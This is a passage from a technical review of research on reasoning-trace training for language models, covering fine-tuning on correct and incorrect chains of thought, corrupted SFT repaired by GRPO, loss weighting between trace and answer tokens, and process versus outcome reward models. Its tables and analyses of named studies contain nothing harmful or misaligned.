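| Llama-3.2-1B | Correct traces | 33.7 | 94.4 |
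| Llama-3.2-1B | Incorrect traces | 28.9 | 86.2 |

On CoTemp QA, fine-tuning on answers alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.35% to 60.33%, and both models did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones.

The results of Bhambri and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the correctness of the training traces does not matter. On bAbI, both models did best with no traces, so correct traces could add little. Llama still scored 8 points lower there with incorrect traces than with correct ones, and both models scored 5 to 6 points lower on MARCO. In a check with an 8-billion-parameter model, incorrect traces did worst.

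On MARCO, models trained to quote the wrong passage quoted the right one more often than models trained on correct traces did (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). The reason is unclear, but training on incorrect traces did not teach these models to pick the wrong passage, so MARCO is a poor test of what happens when a trace has the wrong content.

### What the 28% counts

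The paper's best-known figure is that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This is the share of all test problems on which a model trained on correct traces got both the trace and the answer right, though it is easy to misread as saying that 72% of correct traces led to wrong answers. The figure probably refers to Qwen on CoTemp QA, because the share is lower for Llama and on the other two datasets. When Qwen wrote a correct trace on CoTemp QA, its answer was right 57% of the time.

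The counts that Bhambri and colleagues report also show how accurate Llama was after each kind of trace, once it had been trained on correct ones:

| Dataset | Trace and answer both correct | Accuracy after a correct trace | Accuracy after an incorrect trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | 18% | 48% | 41% |
| MARCO | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| bAbI | 23% | 95% | 94% |

On bAbI the gap is almost zero, so correcting every trace would probably have left accuracy unchanged. On CoTemp QA it is about 7 points. On MARCO the gap is reversed, but this probably does not mean that correct traces harm answers. Some MARCO questions have a number or a name as the answer, while others ask for a description, and Llama may have found the right passage more often for questions whose answers are hard to match word for word. As before, a gap between problems is not necessarily causal.

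### Traces that people found hard to read

The same paper compares how well traces train a model with how well people understand them. For this part, Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on CoTemp QA with four kinds of trace:

- traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on questions it answered correctly
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards from R1's traces and answers
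- the two-step correct traces from the first experiment

They also recruited 100 people, in four groups of 25. Each group read one kind of trace for five questions and rated it on a five-point scale. R1's traces produced the most accurate models but were the hardest to read, averaging 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort. People found the two-step traces significantly more interpretable than R1's.

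For a question about a French politician's positions, the two-step trace is two sentences long. The R1-style trace is about 300 words long and tiring to read. It goes through each position by date and discusses whether the singular "position" in the question rules out giving two answers. It also compares the dates, which the two-step trace does not. R1's traces may have trained better models because they included more of the steps needed to reach the answer, which also made them longer. The experiment doesn't show that being hard to read helped.

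Participants' ratings of faithfulness are weak evidence of how faithful the traces were. The instructions described the trace as an explanation of how the model arrived at its answer, and participants had no way to check that. Each person also saw only one kind of trace, so nobody compared the different kinds directly.

### Corrupting a word problem in 361 ways

Bhambri and colleagues always kept the answer correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, corrupted the trace and the answer separately, then tested whether reinforcement learning could undo the damage. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

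In one of these problems, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. How many students are in the class? GSM8K's solution doubles 6 to get 12 and multiplies by 3/2 to get 18. To corrupt it, a program can replace the 6 with an invented 8 and recalculate everything that follows. That gives three kinds of bad training example:

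| Training example | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 18 |
| Wrong trace, wrong answer | 8 × 2 = 16; 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong trace, right answer | 8 × 2 = 16; 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 18 |
| Right trace, wrong answer | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 24 |

The invented number is one of six types of error that the researchers identified by reading 30 of the model's own wrong outputs. The others are an arithmetic mistake, a wrong operation, a number used in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. The program put the error in either the first or the last equation, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples in steps of 10 percentage points. The six types, two positions, three combinations of trace and answer, and ten proportions make 360 corrupted datasets, in addition to one clean dataset.

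For the main scores, the model gets two attempts at each test problem, and the problem counts as solved if either answer is right. The grading program rejects any answer that doesn't follow a set marker.

After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.61% with clean data and fell steadily as corruption increased, to an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupt. That average does not measure the effect of wrong traces alone, because two-thirds of the corrupted datasets contain wrong answers. Misra and colleagues separated the three kinds of corruption and found that accuracy fell most with right traces and wrong answers, less with wrong traces and wrong answers, and least with wrong traces and right answers.

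The two-factor formula suggests why. An example with a right trace and a wrong answer teaches the model to produce good steps and then discard their result, which directly damages the answer term. When both are wrong, the answer at least follows from the trace. The model learns some bad steps but keeps reporting its last result, so it can still answer correctly when its steps are correct. A wrong trace with a right answer also breaks the link between trace and answer, but it still trains the model on the correct number, as Bhambri's incorrect traces did.

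The content of the steps mattered too. All six types of error lowered accuracy, and an error in the first equation lowered it more than one in the last, presumably because more of the trace depends on the first equation. In the worst of the 360 cases, accuracy fell by 43.57 points, to nearly zero.

### Recovery through rewards on the answer

Misra and colleagues then trained each model with GRPO on the uncorrupted GSM8K problems, rewarding correct answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the result with clean SFT data. The worst individual case ended 1.83 points below the clean result.

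They also tried SFT data with almost no content. Each "form-only" example consists of an addition problem with two numbers, a one-line trace with the result, and the result repeated. In the incorrect version the result is random, such as 26 for 655 + 115. They fine-tuned the model on as few as eight of these examples before running GRPO on the full set of word problems.

| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
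|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K traces | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.30% |

The model can't have learned to solve word problems from eight wrong sums. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught it an output format and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason. They connect this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the view that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format.

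Format explains part of the gap between 35.00% and the other scores. Without SFT, the model's outputs after GRPO were poorly laid out, and the grader accepts only answers marked in the required format. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of problems, and no other starting point beat it by as much as ten points. So it could produce a correct, properly marked answer to most problems, but not reliably.

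It is less clear why the tiny datasets beat thousands of correct traces. The researchers tried six dataset sizes from 8 to 256 examples, each in a correct and an incorrect version, and 11 of the 12 datasets gave better results than all 361 GSM8K datasets, so the advantage is not a fluke of one run. The exception was the set of eight correct sums. Training on wrong sums should not work better than training on right ones, so the 8-point gap between the two sets of eight probably reflects variation between runs.

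Misra and colleagues suggest that long SFT on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries during GRPO. However, the form-only data differ from the GSM8K data in both content and quantity. They don't report training on eight correct GSM8K traces, which would have separated the effects of content and quantity.

They also report that accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after GRPO. This result is less informative than it seems, because the models trained on GSM8K data all scored within a couple of points of one another after GRPO, so there was hardly any variation for SFT accuracy to predict.

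### How far one small model and one dataset can go

The experiment is a strong counterexample to the idea that training has to start with correct reasoning. A long run of GRPO, with right answers available for every problem, removed nearly all the damage from every kind of error in the SFT traces.

But the conditions were favourable. Before this training, OLMo-2-1B solved about 22% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, so many groups of outputs would have contained a right answer for GRPO to reinforce. On problems a model almost never solves, the rewards in most groups would be identical, and the quality of the SFT traces might matter much more. GSM8K solutions are also short, and the corruption left their layout intact.

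The scores measure only the answers. Nobody checked whether the traces had become valid again, so we can't conclude that GRPO restored the model's reasoning. In the maze experiments, GRPO sometimes raised accuracy while making traces less valid. Misra and colleagues suggest that developers could tolerate some wrong steps in synthetic training data if they then reward correct answers. The evidence supports this for a billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, but it is still a hypothesis for larger models and harder problems, as Misra and colleagues partly acknowledge by leaving both to future work.

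### Structure and content in long traces

Reasoning models' traces are much longer than GSM8K solutions and include false starts and corrections. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from them by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct outputs from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the same traces, or with traces that ended in wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

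| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The first figure is the mean of the model's four scores, but the paper's table gives 56.7, which doesn't match those scores. Small differences in the table mean little because one of the four sets has only 30 problems, but the large ones are clear. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training, and replacing them with steps from other problems left the model about 10 points worse than before training.

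Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns from the structure of a long trace and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Their most striking evidence is the result for random digits, but that result has a simple explanation. If a program replaces 70% of digits at random, the right digit still appears in 37% of places: the 30% the program left alone, and 7% where the random digit happened to match. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model trained on enough examples would still learn that the right digit is the most likely. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally likely, so the traces contain no information about which is right, and accuracy collapses. Random errors may therefore do little harm because they cancel out, but a consistent error, such as always using the wrong operation, would not cancel out.

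"Structure" is also a broad term here, because it includes whether each step follows from earlier ones, which is a large part of what makes a trace valid. Shuffling the steps keeps the same words and sums but breaks these connections. More than 92% of the outputs of models trained on shuffled traces began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The models also referred to earlier cases that did not exist. These results support the view that validity matters, even if occasional wrong numbers do not.

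Replacing the steps with those from other problems is close to training on swapped traces, which was harmless in mazes but harmful in synthetic arithmetic. Here, the steps from other problems were harmful even though each example still ended with an intact worked solution to the right problem.

Trained models cope much better with disordered reasoning traces than models in training do. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reasoning models can still get 83% of answers right from a trace whose words have been removed and whose lines are in random order. However, the numbers and the explicit answer have to remain, so the models probably get some of these right just by finding the answer in the text, which is easier than learning from disordered traces how to work it out.

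*Shape of Thought* (2025) also supports the result for traces with wrong final answers. It trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on wrong-answer traces from more capable models, and found that this could work better than training on solutions written by people. The paper proposes two reasons. Many of these traces are only partly wrong, so they contain valid steps to learn from. They are also closer to what the model being trained would write itself, which makes them easier to learn. To test the second reason, the researchers trained on human solutions paraphrased by a language model, and performance improved.

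The source and style of a trace can matter more than whether it reaches the right answer, which complicates any comparison between correct and incorrect traces. In another example, from Li and colleagues, training on short worked solutions from a public dataset lowered their model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas training on long QwQ traces raised it to 89.2%. The long traces include failed attempts and ways of recovering from them. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) similarly identifies the variety of approaches within a trace as the key to teaching a model from it.

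### When models imitated compressed traces

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* that cutting the hesitation out of long traces and training on the rest failed. They took traces from two teacher models, used each token's probability to decide which parts to keep, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the shortened versions. The method assumed that tokens to which a model assigns unusually low probability tend to be detours.

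The reported accuracy fell by 33 to 51 points, but the comparison exaggerates the loss. The original models wrote more than 8,700 tokens on average, while the fine-tuned ones had to stop at 8,192, and the two sets of averages weight the four mathematics tests differently. The paper also gives scores for the original models under the shorter limit. With those scores and equal weights, the results are:

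| Model | Before fine-tuning | Shortened Phi-4 traces | Shortened Qwen3-30B traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The losses are still 31 to 42 points. Many of the wrong outputs ended in loops. When asked about the proper divisors of 284, one model reached the right answer, then repeated that 284 leads to 220 and 220 leads to 284 until it ran out of tokens. The original models tended to give their tokens relatively high probabilities when their answers were right. After fine-tuning, they tended to do so when their answers were wrong, because each repetition in a loop is easy to predict.

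Zeng and colleagues think the compression removed steps that later steps relied on. A correction often begins with a token that the model gave a low probability, so the filter can delete the correction and keep what follows from it. The student then learns to state conclusions without the information that led to them. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they deleted steps.

The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Zeng and colleagues don't report training on the same traces before compression, so some of the loss may come from imitating another model, whether or not its traces are compressed. The Qwen3-30B data also had other problems, since about 71% of the traces opened with stock filler and 18% lacked a marked final answer. The Phi-4 data had little of either problem, but the models trained on them still lost more than 30 points.

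Short traces do not in themselves lower accuracy. Training Qwen3-8B with a version of GRPO that discourages low-probability tokens in overlong outputs cut its average output from 6,252 tokens to 1,476 and raised its accuracy slightly, to 62.7%. The model learned from its own complete attempts, and the reward depended on whether each one reached the right answer, so a correction that the answer needed could survive even if it began with an unlikely word.

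## Training on the reasoning tokens versus training on the answer tokens

Most of the fine-tuning experiments so far changed the text of the traces. A more direct comparison keeps the examples the same and changes which tokens the model learns from. Training almost entirely on the reasoning seems wasteful if only the final answer counts, so several research groups have tried shifting weight from the reasoning tokens to the answer tokens.

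### Loss masks and the 1% figure

In SFT, the loss for an example is a weighted average of the penalties on its tokens:

loss = Σ wₜ × (−log pₜ) ÷ Σ wₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the example's token at position t, and wₜ is that token's weight. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1, while a loss mask sets some to 0. The model still reads the masked tokens as context, but training doesn't push it to produce them.

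Suppose an example has a 500-token trace and a 5-token answer. The answer's share of the weight depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | Weight of each trace token | Weight of each answer token | Answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Average each part separately, then weight the parts equally | 1/500 | 1/5 | 50% |
| The same, with the trace at half weight | 1/1,000 | 1/5 | 67% |
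| Trace masked | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Real traces are often longer. *VCORE* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3 models on mathematics traces that average about 3,155 tokens. At that length, a 5-token answer would get less than 0.2% of the weight.

Masking the trace is different from deleting it, and *Beyond the Answer* (2026) makes the same distinction. If the trace is masked, a model training on the apple problem learns to write 9 after reading "3 + 6 = 9". If the trace is deleted, the model learns to write 9 straight after the question.

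The 1% figure also counts all tokens equally, though some contribute far more to the loss than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that after SFT on long traces, a small share of tokens still has a high loss and provides most of the training signal. The most common of these are words that change the direction of the reasoning, not the details of a calculation.

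The answer tokens are often easy to predict, because the answer already appears near the end of most traces and the model only has to copy it. Suppose a trace has 500 tokens and its answer has five. All five answer tokens and 450 of the trace tokens have a loss of 0.02 each, and the other 50 trace tokens have a loss of 1.5 each. The answer then contributes about 0.1% of the total loss. Giving each answer token 100 times the weight raises that to about 11%, but it can't teach the model much, because the model already predicts those tokens well.

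Some methods therefore ignore the boundary between trace and answer. Gong and colleagues estimate how much a small update on each token would reduce the overall loss, and give more weight to the tokens that would reduce it most. They report better average results than ordinary SFT in mathematics and coding, especially for smaller models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces one token at a time and calls a token critical if the replacement leads to a wrong answer. In the apple trace, the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3" would probably be critical, although it is not part of the answer.

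### Giving the answer more weight

In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary SFT puts too little weight on the answer when the reasoning trace is long. Their method, SFTKey, first trains the model on whole outputs, with tags around the trace and the answer, and then on the same examples with the trace masked. They compared its average accuracy with that of three alternatives on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of science questions and a mixed collection.

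| Model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Answer tokens only, with tags | SFTKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.2% | 67.0% | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B-Base | 57.6% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.7% | 57.2% | 62.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.6% | 54.4% | 55.6% | 55.4% |

SFTKey beat ordinary SFT by 1.5 to 7.2 points, with an average of 4.9. For the first three models in the table, most or all of the gain came from one dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, where accuracy rose by 29, 19 and 15 points. Shi and colleagues don't analyse which errors disappeared on that dataset. Better formatting may explain some of Qwen3-8B's gain, since the share of its outputs in the right format rose from 85% to 98%. It can't explain much of Qwen2.5-7B's gain, because that model's share rose by only about 4 points.

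SFTKey also trains for longer than ordinary SFT, and there is no control that trains ordinary SFT for the same length of time. The two middle columns are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the mask. Training on answer tokens alone gave higher accuracy for four of the five models, by 1.2 to 7.2 points, and lower for Qwen3-8B.

However, answer-only training badly damaged the layout of the outputs. With Qwen2.5-7B, 96% of outputs had the tags in the right places after training on all tokens, and none did after training on answers alone. For SmolLM3-3B, the share fell from 96% to 7%. This is expected because the mask removes any penalty for failing to write the trace and its tags. SFTKey's first stage teaches the layout, and the model retains most of it after the second stage.

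In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) instead shift the loss weight gradually from the reasoning trace to the answer. Their method, SCALe, averages the loss over the trace and the answer separately, so the length of each doesn't affect how much it counts. The trace's weight falls smoothly from 1.0 to 0.5, while the answer's weight stays at 1.0. The tag that closes the trace counts as part of the answer.

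The IBM Research team tested SCALe on three models that answer questions about images. SCALe was more accurate than ordinary SFT in all six combinations of model and dataset, but by only 0.9 points on average. The largest gain was for LLaVA on science questions, from 80.2% to 82.6%. In a check with one model, equal and constant weights achieved about a third of SCALe's gain, and the schedule added the rest. The differences in that check were all about half a point or less, too small to say much about the schedule without repeated runs.

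Much of the improvement may come from models finishing their outputs more often. An output that never reaches an answer counts as wrong, and SCALe reduced the share of such outputs by 1.1 points on average, slightly more than it raised accuracy. Giving extra weight to the closing tag would have this effect even if the model reasoned no better. Ghita and Desai (2026) found a similar problem in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, where they trained a small Qwen3 model to match a larger one's token probabilities. The small model often failed to close its trace when their simplified training targets could leave out the tags around it. They now give the trace and the answer half the weight each, which they say worked better in a companion study than weighting every token equally.

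SCALe also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. After a round of GRPO that rewarded correct answers and well-placed tags, models first trained with SCALe scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher than models first trained with ordinary SFT.

### Training on the decision alone

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or answer directly, to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Each answer consists only of that choice, and speaking is correct about 13% of the time. They trained the model on these decisions in two ways. In one, the examples contained no reasoning traces. In the other, the examples included traces that the model had written before correct decisions, but the loss covered only the decision.

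The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the moments for speaking and the moments for silence equally, so a model that always speaks scores badly.

| Training | Deciding directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Decisions without traces | 0.620 | 0.367 |
| Decisions after masked traces | not reported | 0.455 |

Training without reasoning traces produced the best decisions. The untrained model missed 58% of opportunities to speak when it reasoned first, while the trained model missed 8% when it answered directly, though unwanted interruptions rose from 23% to 28%. But when the trained model had to reason first, it did worse than before training, even though the training examples contained no bad traces. The model uses the same weights to answer directly and to reason first, so training one can disrupt the other.

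The damage may depend on the model. After the same kind of training, the larger Qwen3-30B scored 0.713 when answering directly and 0.562 when reasoning first. The untrained model had scored only 0.494 with reasoning, so training seems to have improved both modes, although Mendi and Bent describe these results as the same degradation.

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the decision from the 8-billion-parameter model's internal states. In the untrained model, a probe could predict the decision reliably only from states after the reasoning trace. In the model trained to decide directly, a probe could predict it almost perfectly from the states at the end of the prompt. Decision training had moved the computation of the decision to before the first written token, so the output doesn't show it.

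The masked version still wrote traces on about 99% of test examples, but its decisions did not improve. Mendi and Bent point out that it was trained only on cases the model already got right. The decision was also nearly certain by the end of the traces for those cases, so the loss on it would have been close to zero.

They attribute the fall in its score to training data with too many moments that called for speaking. That explains part of the fall, since the score was 0.357 when half the examples called for speaking. But the score was 0.455 when 13% did, the same share as in the test, so the excess doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The rest may be chance, since the error rates in the main comparison imply that only about 38 of its 400 test moments called for speaking.

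### Explanations after the answer

If a reasoning trace helps only by providing steps towards the answer, it should not help when it comes after the answer. Wei and colleagues found this when prompting LaMDA. In training, however, a trace placed after the answer can still help.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write explanations for the correct answers to everyday reasoning questions, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably pitch a baseball faster. They then fine-tuned three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on each of three datasets, with the explanation before the answer, after it, or left out. In some runs, they also shuffled the words of each explanation. The table shows the mean score for each kind of training across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

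| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 72.0% |

Putting the explanation after the answer worked better than putting it before in all nine cases. In a transformer, no token can affect the tokens before it, so these explanations could not have served as reasoning steps and must have helped by changing the weights. The model predicts an explanation using its internal states at earlier positions, including those of the question, and training changes the weights that produce these states. The model also uses these weights to produce the answer. For example, when the explanation mentions that bodybuilders are stronger than nerds, the model may learn to make strength more prominent in its representation of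 the question, which helps it answer before it has written anything.

This would also explain why word order hardly mattered when the explanation came after the answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the words of the explanation that most influenced the answer, the models did as well as with full explanations. Keeping words chosen by a simple similarity measure gave no benefit over training on answers alone.

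Shuffling greatly reduced accuracy when the explanation came first, because the model had to write its own jumbled explanation and then answer from it. The 32.7% probably also reflects many outputs with no usable answer. On one dataset with two options per question, two of the three models scored below 35%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Putting the explanation before the answer might work better on harder problems. These questions mostly call for knowledge, and a model can often answer them in a single run. In Puduppully and colleagues' synthetic arithmetic tasks, models trained without traces scored close to chance on long problems, and an explanation that comes after the answer can't supply intermediate results for it.

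### Leaving the answer out of the loss

*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) also puts the answer first. Its first experiments used a prompt that tells a model to state its answer immediately and then justify it. Across ten open-weight models and nine tests, this gave higher accuracy than asking for the answer alone in 83% of cases. The model gives its answer before it writes any justification, so the improvement must come from the instruction, and a user can stop the model after the answer without losing that improvement. Asking for a summary instead of a justification did not help in the same way. For three models tested on GPQA, average accuracy was 33.7% with neither request, 35.9% with a justification to follow and 32.6% with a summary to follow.

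These gains are small compared with those from writing out reasoning steps. On GSM8K, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 46.7% to 47.7%. When the model could reason before answering, it scored 97.4%.

Sin and colleagues then trained models to give justifications. For about 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, they had each model write its own justification for the correct answer, and they computed the loss only on the justification. To test the effect of leaving out the answer, they repeated the training with the answer included in the loss and everything else the same, using three models, three tests and three runs of each kind of training.

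Leaving the answer out gave higher accuracy in all nine settings, by 0.80 to 4.17 points. That seems to contradict SFTKey, but the result looks different beside the scores that the same paper gives for the same models with the prompt and no training:

| Model | Test | No training | Loss on answer and justification | Loss on justification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | AMC 10 | 10.8% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
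| Qwen3.5-4B | GPQA | 42.9% | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MMLU-Pro | 45.6% | 44.9% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | AMC 10 | 15.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | GPQA | 39.8% | 35.5% | 39.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 54.6% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AMC 10 | 33.0% | 32.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | 49.2% | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU-Pro | 53.4% | 51.7% | 53.3% |

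AMC 10 is a school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Across these nine settings, training on justifications alone barely changed accuracy, while including the answer lowered it every time. The advantage of masking the answer here was therefore that it avoided this drop.

The position of the answer probably explains the harm. In SFTKey's examples, the answer follows a trace, so the model can learn to report the result of its steps. Here the answer comes straight after the question, so the loss trains the model to guess a whole number for problems that may need many steps. With only 3,500 problems, each seen three times, memorising may be the easiest way to lower that loss, and memorised numbers don't help with multiple-choice questions about science. The two results are compatible because answer tokens can be good training targets when they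 come after useful steps but poor ones when they come before them.

Sin and colleagues also report that justification training beat the prompt alone in 73% of 90 comparisons across ten models, by at most 7.5 points. This is some evidence that text after the answer can improve the answer, but many of the gains are no larger than the difference between runs. For example, Ministral-3-14B scored 53.6% on MMLU-Pro in the main experiment and averaged 54.9% in the comparison of masks. The results of Wadhwa and colleagues are stronger evidence, at least for small models and everyday questions. Sin and colleagues also cite work on vision tasks in which training with the answer first did worse than training with no reasoning.

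### Accuracy on other tasks and the fate of the trace

The gains from answer training are mostly on the task the model was trained for. SFTKey, SCALe and *Why2Speak* all used test questions of the same kind as their training examples. *Post-Reasoning* tested transfer and found that training on answers to mathematics problems lowered accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro by 0.7 to 4.3 points compared with the untrained model. Those answers came before any reasoning, so this result doesn't show how well SFTKey would transfer. A direct test would train models on one kind of problem with the trace masked, then test them on another.

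Tasks with many steps seem to need reasoning traces in the training data. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to operate websites by imitating a more capable one. The model completed 41.5% of test tasks when the training examples included the reasoning and 33.6% when they didn't. Cutting each block of reasoning short was worse than removing it. The model completed 31.0% of tasks when blocks were cut to 500 characters and 26.8% when they were cut to 250. The paper suggests the model learned to stop reasoning partway through. This is consistent with the damage Zeng and colleagues found after compressing traces.

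Training on the answers alone can work better when developers want a model to answer without a reasoning trace. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) trains a direct-answering model alongside a reasoning model. When the training outputs included reasoning traces, both models immediately got worse and did not recover, but training on the answers alone worked.

Developers who want a model to keep its reasoning trace have to protect it during fine-tuning, even when the new training data contain no traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies how reasoning models lose their traces during such fine-tuning. If each example has an empty space where the trace should be, the ordinary loss rewards the model for leaving it empty. Masking the empty space removes that reward while the model still learns the answer. But masking does not train the model to write a useful trace, and the masked model in *Why2Speak* kept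 its traces without making better decisions.

It is also unclear whether extra weight on the answer makes a model use its trace more. Perek and colleagues believe that SCALe ties the answer to the trace, and they give the example of a question about whether half of the planets are mostly gas. After ordinary SFT, the model correctly counted two gas planets out of eight but still answered yes. After SCALe, it made the same count and answered no. This is only one example, and the model could have reached the better answer from the picture and the question alone. Testing this would require changing the count in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

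## Rewarding each step versus rewarding the answer

In reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on the trace, the answer, or both, so developers also have to decide how much weight to give each. Process reward models (PRMs), which score the steps, can be used to choose the best of several finished solutions or to train the model that writes them. A PRM that is good at choosing solutions can still give poor rewards in training.

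### Building a process reward model

The most direct way to build a PRM is to have people label steps. Uesato and colleagues had annotators compare each solution with a reference and mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. They counted every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every step after it as incorrect. From 1,560 solutions, they got 9,856 step labels.

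In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset. To avoid spending effort on obvious errors, they mainly showed labellers solutions that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

Developers then fine-tune a language model on the labels to predict the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to rank whole solutions. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give a score of 0.84, while 0.99, 0.40 and 0.99 give 0.39, so one doubtful step greatly lowers the score.

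A cheaper method needs only the correct final answers. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step with the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. In the apple problem, if seven of eight continuations succeed after "23 − 20 = 3" and one of eight after "23 − 20 = 4", the steps get labels of 0.875 and 0.125.

These labels measure a step's value, which is the chance that it leads to the right answer, rather than its correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two. A correct step can have a low value if the model usually fails to complete the solution from there, while an error can have a high value if the model usually corrects it later.

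A third method uses language models to label the steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. On a set of 788 steps, the majority vote matched the researchers' own labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Giving the checking model the correct answer produced slightly worse training data than the vote. The model tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and to reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong.

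### Why good selection doesn't guarantee good training

In selection, often called best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to a problem and a program returns the one the PRM scores highest. The model's weights stay the same, so selection can help only if at least one solution is right. In training, the PRM's score becomes the reward, and the model learns to write more of whatever scored well.

The PRM's mistakes matter more in training than in choosing among solutions. Suppose it wrongly approves a kind of bad step that appears in one solution in a thousand. A program choosing among ten solutions will rarely come across that step. In training, the step earns a high reward whenever it appears, so the model writes it more often, and it may eventually appear in most solutions. Choosing among thousands of solutions can also turn up such steps, but it doesn't make the model write more of them.

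Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude from their review that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome-based models at choosing solutions when reliable step scores are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

### The first full comparison

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one faulty step. People judged trace error on 200 problems per model.

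The model wrote 96 solutions for each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model then determined the answer. Some systems used an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. In the table, "answer filtering" is the STaR method of training on traces that reach the right answer.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
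|---|---|---|---|
| Answer filtering | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human traces | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer filtering | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human traces | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
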